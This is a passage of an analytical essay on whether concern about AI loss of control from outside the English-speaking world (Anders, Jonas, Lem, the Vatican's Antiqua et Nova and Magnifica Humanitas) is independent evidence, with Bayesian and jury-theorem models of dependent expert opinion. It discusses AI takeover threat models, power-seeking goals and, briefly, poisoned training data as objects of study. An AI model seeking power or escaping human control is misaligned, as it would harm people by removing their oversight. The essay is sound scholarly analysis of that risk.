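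In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man"), whose first volume came out in 1956, the German philosopher Günther Anders argues that people feel ashamed beside their own products, which are better made than they are and easier to replace. He also describes a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. Someone can help build a bomb that would kill millions without being able to picture or feel what that means. Anders hardly discusses intelligent machines.

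In one example that does involve a computer, Anders recounts that during the Korean War the American authorities took General MacArthur off a decision that might have started a world war and gave it to an "electric brain". Whether or not it happened exactly that way, Anders was less interested in how clever the machine was than in the people who preferred its judgement to a human being's. He expected a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons and by people who could not comprehend what they were doing.

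Hans Jonas asked how to act when a new technology might lead to disaster and nobody can predict its effects. In *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979; in English, *The Imperative of Responsibility*), he answers that people should give more weight to predictions of doom than of bliss. He argues that they may gamble with their own interests but not with the existence of humanity. He adds that people are free to take the first step with a technology but much less free afterwards, because each step makes the next harder to avoid.

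The rule covers how to act on a possibility, but not how likely that possibility is. It is also less clear than it looks, because people on both sides can predict doom. I. J. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so someone who believed him could cite Jonas in favour of building it.

Jonas would also have rejected part of the standard argument. In a 1953 essay, he criticised cybernetics for treating machines as if they had purposes. In his view, a torpedo that follows its target carries out the purpose of the people who fired it and has none of its own. Bostrom could reply that a machine that steers towards a target is dangerous whatever we call the steering. But Jonas cannot simply be counted among those who foresaw the danger of machines with the wrong goals.

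| Step in the standard argument | Lem | Anders | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may surpass people intellectually | Yes | Only in part: products make people feel inferior | No |
| They may improve themselves | Yes, in *Golem XIV* | No | No |
| They may have goals that differ from ours | Yes, in *Golem XIV* | No | No: he denied that machines have purposes |
| Almost any goal gives them a reason to seek power | No | No | No |
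| People may lose control | Yes, by relying on decisions they cannot check | Yes, by handing decisions over | Yes, of technology in general |
| The result may be a catastrophe for humanity | Possible, but not his main point | Yes, through nuclear weapons | Yes, through technology in general |

All three thought that people might lose control of what they had made, but none argued that a machine with almost any goal would seek power. Thorstad and other critics dispute that last claim, so these writers cannot be cited to defend it.

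Anders and Jonas are not independent of each other either, though neither man's thinking came out of the English-language debate on AI. Both were German Jews who studied with the philosopher Martin Heidegger, fled the Nazis and spent many years in the United States. Both wrote under the threat of the atomic bomb.

### What the Vatican's footnotes show

In January 2025, with Pope Francis's approval, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a document on artificial and human intelligence. It draws on Catholic teaching but also uses the vocabulary of the modern AI debate. *Antiqua et Nova* mentions artificial general intelligence and "superintelligence", and it says that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to whole regions or even to humanity.

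The passage on existential risk is in the section on war. It begins with weapons that choose their own targets, and says it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines that could destroy on a large scale. No footnote identifies the researchers. The notes to that paragraph cite Pope Francis and *Gaudium et Spes*, a 1965 text in which the Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of modern war. The document therefore takes its claim about AI from unnamed researchers, and takes the claim seriously because of an older Catholic teaching about weapons.

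The document has more than 200 footnotes, and most of them refer to popes, councils, saints and scripture. A few cite Turing, the American computer scientist John McCarthy, UNESCO and the United Nations. None cites Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Russell. The document does use the word "superintelligence", which may have come from reading Bostrom, but by 2025 it could also have come from a newspaper.

The notes do show one contact with the technology industry. At least seven of them cite a speech that Francis gave in 2023 to the Minerva Dialogues. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the American bishops' conference, explains that these meetings brought church leaders together with executives from Silicon Valley companies, including Google and LinkedIn. The meetings had been going on for nearly ten years. The notes cite the pope's speech but contain nothing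 that the industry said to him.

Most of the document's own reasoning is about human beings. It says that human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, relationships and a desire for truth, while AI performs tasks without thinking. On this view, even a future general AI that seemed truly intelligent would be only a set of functions. Like the Chinese room argument, this view gives no reason to doubt the danger.

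The religious part also contains a warning about control that doesn't come from Bostrom. Scripture forbids people to worship what they have made, and the authors fear that AI will be a more seductive idol than those of the Psalms, which "have mouths but do not speak". People who turn to it as something greater than themselves would become enslaved to their own work. On this account, people give up control willingly, without the machine having to take it. Anders feared much the same. The resemblance may not be a coincidence, since the notes cite Heidegger, who taught him, and Hannah Arendt, who was once married to him.

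The Vatican also says that the theoretical risks of AI deserve attention, but it calls misuse by malicious people "more immediate and pressing". The Chinese think tank CAICT later ranked loss of control similarly, as did many of the AI researchers who described their worries in their own words. A headline that the Vatican "warns of existential risk" would be accurate but would misrepresent its priorities.

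The next pope gave the subject much more authority with the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the founding text of Catholic teaching on workers and industry. The date suggests that he regards AI as a question of labour and justice at least as much as one of survival. PBS News' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reports that he asked for strong regulation, urged developers to work for the common good instead of profit, and condemned a "culture of power" behind the AI race.

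The encyclical is a doubtful example of concern from outside the English-speaking world. Leo is the first pope born in the United States, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation on 25 May. Olah's presence shows that the Vatican was in direct contact with one of the companies whose leaders had drawn wide attention to the danger, though not that he influenced the text.

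### The cases side by side

The last column of the table below is a judgement of how hard it would have been to predict each case's concern about control from the English-language argument about superintelligence. A high rating does not mean that the concern is well founded or that it is about superintelligence.

| Case | Date | Main sources | Local contribution | Likely independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
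| Turchin, Russia | From 2008 or earlier | Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whom he translated | Classifications of risk; warnings about Russian accidents | Low |
| Tokyo conference, Japan | 2023 | Talks by Western researchers | Doubt that an uncontrollable machine would be hostile | Low for the concern, higher for the doubt |
| Yamakawa, Japan | From 2015 | Brain science and AI research | The hope that AI could keep the peace | Moderate, but he mainly feared people |
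| El Mhamdi and Hoang, Switzerland and France | From about 2017 | Research on unreliable computers; contact with Western safety groups | Proofs and experiments on poisoned data | High on poisoned data, low on shutdown |
| CeSIA, France | 2024 | The international safety movement | Teaching and diplomacy in France | Low |
| ILINA, Kenya | From the early 2020s | Cambridge's centre on existential risk | The role of countries that build no advanced AI | Low on the threat, higher on the response |
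| Observatory of catastrophic risks, Spanish-speaking countries | From the early 2020s | The same Cambridge centre | Regional plans for regulation and food | Low on the threat, higher on the response |
| Lem, Poland | 1964 and 1981 | Wiener and Ashby | Rule by machines that nobody can check; a superior mind that goes its own way | Fairly high |
| Anders, Germany and Austria | 1956 | Heidegger; the atomic bomb | People who hand over decisions and cannot imagine the results | High, but not about superintelligence |
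| Jonas, Germany and the United States | 1979 | Heidegger; fear of modern technology | A rule for acting when disaster is possible | High, but not about superintelligence |
| *Antiqua et Nova*, Vatican | 2025 | Catholic teaching; unnamed AI researchers | AI as an idol; a link to teaching on war | Low on existential risk, high on idolatry |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, Vatican | 2026 | Catholic social teaching; contact with AI companies | AI as a question of work and power | Mixed |

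## How much should agreement from another country count?

People who live far apart are less likely to share books, teachers and colleagues, but distance is only a clue to whether they formed their views independently. Cecil Abungu in Nairobi has ties to researchers in Cambridge, while Zhang Bo and Andrew Yao, who both work at Tsinghua University, worry for partly different reasons. If we already know what two people share, the distance between them is no further evidence of independence.

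In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish two ways opinions can depend on each other. Opinions are causally dependent if one affects the other, as when a student copies a classmate. They are probabilistically dependent if learning one makes the other easier to predict. The opinions of a Chinese and an American scientist who have never heard of each other are causally independent, but may still be correlated because both scientists read *Superintelligence*. How much their agreement should count as evidence depends on that correlation.

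### What independence requires

Good judges of any question agree more often than chance would predict, because the truth influences all of them. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, a second is more likely to think so too, because the defendant probably is guilty. This kind of correlation is harmless, so a useful definition of independence has to exclude it. The definition should be based on how the opinions would be related if we already knew the truth.

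Knowing the truth is not enough, however. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that sunny weather makes every juror more inclined to see the good in the defendant. Even if we know that he is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit makes it likelier that the sun is out, and so that the next juror will vote the same way. We have to fix the weather as well. Two opinions are conditionally independent if, once we know the truth of the claim and everything that influenced both people, one opinion tells us nothing more about the other:

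P(B agrees | truth, shared sources, A agrees) = P(B agrees | truth, shared sources)

Here P means "the probability that" and the vertical bar means "given". For AI risk, the shared sources might include Bostrom's book, the news of the attack on Hugging Face and a weekend at the same conference.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that opinions usually meet this condition as long as none of them influences another. People who sign a joint statement after days of discussion have influenced one another, so it is safer to use what they thought before they met. The proof also leaves out predictions that affect their own outcome, such as a forecast of a bank run that causes one. Warnings about AI could instead prevent the disaster they predict, if governments believe them. This problem mostly disappears if the claim is about what would happen without extra precautions, because that does not depend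 on whether anyone heeds the warning.

### One test and a hundred doctors

The case for trusting large groups goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. In the standard version of his jury theorem, people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If the truth is the only influence they share, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. Under these conditions, a few thousand scientists worried about AI would almost certainly be right.

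Dietrich and Spiekermann think such conditions are rare, because people's judgments nearly always have common causes besides the truth. In their example, a team of doctors has to decide whether a woman is pregnant, and their test gives a false negative. All the doctors will probably get it wrong, and bringing in a hundred more to read the same result would not help.

They therefore divide problems into easy ones, where the shared evidence points towards the truth, and hard ones, where it misleads. In their simplest model, everyone is equally likely to be right on an easy problem, and equally likely to be wrong on a hard one. As the group grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the share of problems that are easy, rather than 100%.

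Suppose 70% of problems are easy, and each expert is right 60% of the time on those and 40% of the time on the others. One expert is then right 54% of the time and a majority of 101 experts about 69% of the time, but no group, however large, can do better than 70%. *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, a companion paper, reaches a similar result and describes large crowds as "fallible but better than small groups".

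AI risk is a single problem, so the 70% must be a reader's confidence that the shared evidence is not misleading. More readers of the same argument, in however many countries, cannot raise that confidence above 70%, but different evidence can. Suppose a second large group relies on a separate body of evidence that is also 70% likely to point the right way. If the two groups agree, and we started with no preference for either answer, the chance that they are right is about 84%. The second group helps because it adds evidence, as a second pregnancy test or a new laboratory experiment would.

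### What are twenty experts worth?

The jury model treats opinions as votes, but experts may instead estimate a quantity, such as the year in which machines will match people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, explain that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. This effective number is a simple way to express how much dependence reduces the information in the experts' estimates.

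To calculate it, suppose that *n* experts each make an estimate and we take the average. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average (the usual measure of how widely it strays from the truth) is one *n*th of the variance for a single expert. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, less of the error cancels out, and the group is worth only

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent experts. When ρ is 0, this equals *n*. When ρ is 1, it equals one, because everybody makes the same mistake.

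The correlation ρ is between experts' errors, not their opinions, because experts who are all exactly right agree perfectly without sharing any error. It can be pictured as the share of the variance in each expert's error that comes from shared sources, with the rest being the expert's own. A correlation of 0.6 means that shared sources account for 60% of that variance.

In an invented example, ten English-language experts have errors correlated at 0.6. They count as 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.56, independent opinions. Ten more experts of the same kind would raise the total only to 1.61, and no number of them could raise it above 1.67.

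Now add ten Chinese experts instead. They are also correlated at 0.6 among themselves, because they share universities, officials and colleagues, but their correlation with the first ten may be lower. With more than one correlation we need the general form of the formula:

*n*² ÷ the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix

The matrix is a table with a row and a column for each expert. Each entry is the correlation between two experts, or 1 where an expert's own row and column cross. Within each group of ten, the entries are ten 1s and ninety 0.6s, which add up to 64. The other 200 entries pair an English-language expert with a Chinese one. If those are all 0.4, the table adds up to 64 + 64 + 80 = 208, and the twenty experts count as 400 ÷ 208, or 1.92, independent experts.

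| Group | Correlation between the first ten and the second ten | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten English-language experts | – | 1.56 |
| Twenty English-language experts | 0.6 | 1.61 |
| Ten English-language and ten Chinese experts | 0.4 | 1.92 |
| The same | 0.1 | 2.70 |
| The same | 0 | 3.13 |

Even with no correlation between the countries, the twenty experts count as little more than three independent ones, because opinions within each group are so strongly correlated. But the Chinese experts add far more evidence than ten more English-language experts would, even if the correlation between the countries is 0.4.

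Most of the gain from adding Chinese experts comes from the first few. At a correlation of 0.1, a single Chinese expert would raise the effective number from 1.56 to about 2.29, if we gave that one estimate the extra weight it deserves. The other nine would add only about another 0.4. Clemen and Winkler warn that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly when sources are dependent. A reader who has found one Chinese scientist with separate reasons for concern would therefore do better to look next for someone with different reasons, perhaps in a third country, than for nine of that scientist's colleagues.

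The correlations in this example are not unusually high. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, suggests that ten similar experts may give as much information as two or three independent sources. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.44. The magazine also warns that similar forecasts can look more certain than they are, because dependence pulls them together whether or not they are accurate.

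The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that we take a plain average of their estimates. It also leaves out any bias that pushes everyone's estimates in the same direction. If scientists all over the world exaggerated dangers to win research money, the average would be too high however many we asked. And because the formula measures how precise an average is, it gives the same result whether the experts agree or not, so we can't use it to work out how far a "yes" from China should move our own opinion.

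### From an endorsement to a probability

Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the weight of another country's endorsement depends on how much more likely that endorsement would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a reader starts by giving a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that advanced AI would escape human control unless people took extra precautions. An expert then endorses the claim. If the reader thinks this endorsement is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If the endorsement were only 1.2 times as likely, the odds would become 1.2 to 9, or about 12%.

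The ratio depends on what the expert would have said if the claim were false. Someone who endorses every alarming claim about technology might well have endorsed this one whether it was true or not, so the ratio is close to one.

A second endorsement with a likelihood ratio of three would raise the probability from 25% to 50%, but only if it was conditionally independent of the first. Otherwise, the ratio has to be recalculated as how much likelier the second endorsement was if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the first expert had already endorsed it. The philosophical dispute about followers starts from this calculation.

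### Can a follower add evidence?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show that their agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right. Each follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is exactly one, even for a thousand followers.

A follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time still adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. In Barnett's example, a student rolls a die and copies his neighbour's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answers sometimes differ from hers, but nobody who has already seen her paper learns anything from his. Differences between a borrowed text and its source are therefore weak evidence of independent judgement. Liu and colleagues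 changed Bostrom's "plausible" catastrophe into an inevitable one in their 2021 paper, but this does not show that they had tested his argument.

A follower's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The follower may reach the belief separately, for example through his own experiment. Or he may listen to the guru's reasons, look for objections the guru never considered, and agree only after finding that they fail.

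The philosopher John Pollock had suggested treating two experts' opinions as independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people who work on the same subject are so often influenced, directly or indirectly, by the same third expert. Goldman's objection applies well to AI risk, since *Superintelligence* and the news about AI have reached researchers almost everywhere.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide whom to believe, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. One argument against Goldman is that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. Climate scientists who have not checked a colleague's calculation can still judge her competence much better than the public can, so if they believe her and not her critic,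 that is evidence in her favour.

A follower who vouches for an author can make us more confident that the author is reliable, but can't make the author's opinion count for more than it would if we were already sure of that. If a reliable author's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of three, no number of people who merely vouch for the author can raise it to four.

Coady also sees an important truth behind Goldman's principle, and explains it using economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose. After the first few have chosen the same way, the next person may reasonably conclude that they know more than he does and go along with them despite his own evidence, and everyone after him may do the same. Each person behaves sensibly, but no one can tell from the later choices what those people privately knew.

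Jennifer Lackey gives some weight to followers who check the claims they adopt. She also rejects the general principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds no support. She agrees that a follower who merely repeats a claim adds nothing, but as Barnett explains, her reason is that he formed his belief irrationally and so was never the equal of the person he copied. On her view, we can ignore him without any special rule about dependence.

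Barnett replies that a parrot that copies a reliable person is as accurate as that person. Someone who selects experts by their record would include the parrot, and would then need a rule to avoid counting the same opinion twice. His chicken experts are a harder case for Lackey. Each of them is rational and accurate, but they all use the same method and still count as only one expert.

Barnett also argues that when a follower checks only the author's reliability, the check is evidence but the follower's agreement adds nothing to it. If we already know that a student vetted his neighbour and found her trustworthy, his copied answer is no further evidence that she is right. The vetting would count just as much if he had missed the exam. In the same way, a Chinese scientist who calls Bostrom a careful thinker gives us some evidence about Bostrom, whether or not he goes on to endorse the conclusion.

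In practice, these philosophers disagree less than they seem to. All of them allow that a follower who might have rejected a false view can add evidence by accepting it. Lackey calls the follower's opinion dependent but says it still matters, whereas Goldman and Barnett would call it partly independent. Under either label, readers can judge what the opinion is worth by asking how likely the follower was to reject the view if it was false.

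### A scientist reads a translation

Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Brazilian overview of this debate, describe a case much like that of a scientist who reads the standard argument in translation. Two experts separately read the same new book, which contains the only evidence for some claim in their field, and both come to believe the claim. A layperson who hears from both experts has more reason to believe it than one who hears from only one, because each expert has judged the book using their own expertise.

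How much another person's agreement should raise a reader's confidence depends on how good that person is at finding mistakes. Suppose an English-language author's endorsement has already raised a reader's probability that a claim is true from 10% to 25%. A Chinese scientist then reads the author's argument in translation and accepts it. For simplicity, assume he would certainly have accepted it if the claim was true.

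| How the Chinese scientist reached his view | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| He would have repeated anything the author wrote | 1 | 25% |
| He would have rejected a false claim one time in six | 1.2 | 29% |
| He would have rejected a false claim half the time | 2 | 40% |
| He had separate evidence as good as the author's | 3 | 50% |

In this example, agreement from someone who borrowed the argument but read it attentively counts for a good deal, though less than agreement from someone with separate evidence. If the reader seldom notices mistakes, his agreement counts for little more than that of someone who repeats the argument without checking it.

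Agreement from a scientist who is hard to persuade can count for even more. Suppose he would accept the argument half the time if the claim was true, but only one time in ten if it was false. His acceptance has a ratio of five and would raise the probability from 25% to about 63%, while his rejection should lower it to about 16%. William Wang examined Kurzweil's version of the argument in 2015 and dismissed it. If he had later endorsed the concern after reading Bostrom, his endorsement would have told us more than one from someone who had always loved stories about intelligent machines.

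These figures are for one reader of the argument. If three scientists each had an independent 50% chance of catching a mistake, the ratio for their joint acceptance would be eight. If they had the same training and so would all catch or all miss the same mistake, the ratio would stay at two. Translating the argument makes little difference to this. A Chinese machine-learning researcher may overlook the same weak step as an American one because they learned the same mathematics, while a philosopher or an economist in either country might notice it.

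The calculation also depends on which part of the argument a scientist is qualified to judge. An expert on neural networks may be very good at spotting a false claim about how engineers train AI systems, but no better than anyone else at judging whether a machine with almost any goal would seek power. The expert's acceptance of the whole argument may then be strong evidence for the first claim, with a high likelihood ratio, and very weak evidence for the second, with a ratio close to one.

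### Pressure and selective quotation

So far the example has assumed that scientists say what they think. Political pressure influences their opinions, or at least their public statements, without being related to the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann would call it a non-evidential cause, like the weather in the jury room. The direction of the pressure matters a great deal.

Suppose a scientist who can speak freely would warn about AI 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it is not. His warning is then three times as likely if the danger is real. Now suppose there is an even chance that officials have told all scientists to warn, and that everyone would comply. A warning is now 80% likely if the danger is real and 60% likely if it is not, which is only 1.33 times as likely. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise that only to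 about 13% after hearing one warning.

More warnings do not help, because if ten scientists all speak up, the most likely explanation is that officials told them to. The ratio then falls to 1.006, which leaves the reader's estimate at almost exactly 10%. If the ten had been free and independent, their warnings would have multiplied the odds by nearly 60,000. A few dissenters would make the warnings more convincing by showing that people were free to disagree.

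Pressure to keep quiet has the opposite effect. Suppose it silences half of the scientists who would otherwise have warned. A warning is now 30% likely if the danger is real and 10% likely if it is not. The ratio is still three, so a warning is as strong evidence as before, but silence is weaker evidence. One scientist's silence should now lower the probability that the danger is real from 10% to only about 8%, rather than to about 5% as it would without pressure.

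Chinese scientists have probably felt both kinds of pressure, and warnings that echo an official line should be discounted more. An official line raises the correlation among the Chinese experts. If that correlation rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in the earlier example, with the correlation between countries still at 0.1, the effective number of opinions among the twenty experts would fall from 2.70 to 2.29.

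Selective quotation can do more damage than either. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 AI scientists, each with a 5% chance of warning of catastrophe if the danger is real and a 2% chance if it is not, we would expect about 50 warnings in the first case and 20 in the second. A writer who wants ten quotations for an article is almost certain to find them either way, so the article should hardly change a reader's mind. A reader who mistook those ten for a random sample of independent opinions would multiply the odds that the danger is real by more than 9,000.

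The remedy is to ask how many people the writer could have quoted. If a careful count found about 50 warnings among the 1,000, that would be evidence of danger, because we would expect 20 if there were no danger.

### Nobody has measured the correlations

All the correlations and ratios in these examples are invented. Nobody has measured the real values for expert opinion on AI risk, either within China or between China and the English-speaking world.

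In other fields, people who combine expert judgements can estimate how correlated the experts' errors are by checking, on questions with known answers, whether the same experts tend to be too high or too low together. This is hard to do for a catastrophe that has not happened. Short-term forecasts are a partial substitute. If Chinese and Western experts separately made a few dozen forecasts like the London declaration's on cyberattacks, the results would show how often they were wrong in the same direction. Even then, experts might share errors about next year's cyberattacks but not about superintelligence, or the reverse.

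Until someone does this, the evidence about citations, careers and reasons can only suggest whether a correlation is likely to be high or low, and is seldom enough to distinguish 0.4 from 0.1. In the invented example, that difference changes the count by less than one independent opinion. The correlation within each country gets less attention but may matter more. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.6, with 0.1 between the countries, the same twenty experts would count as 4.26 independent opinions instead of 2.70.
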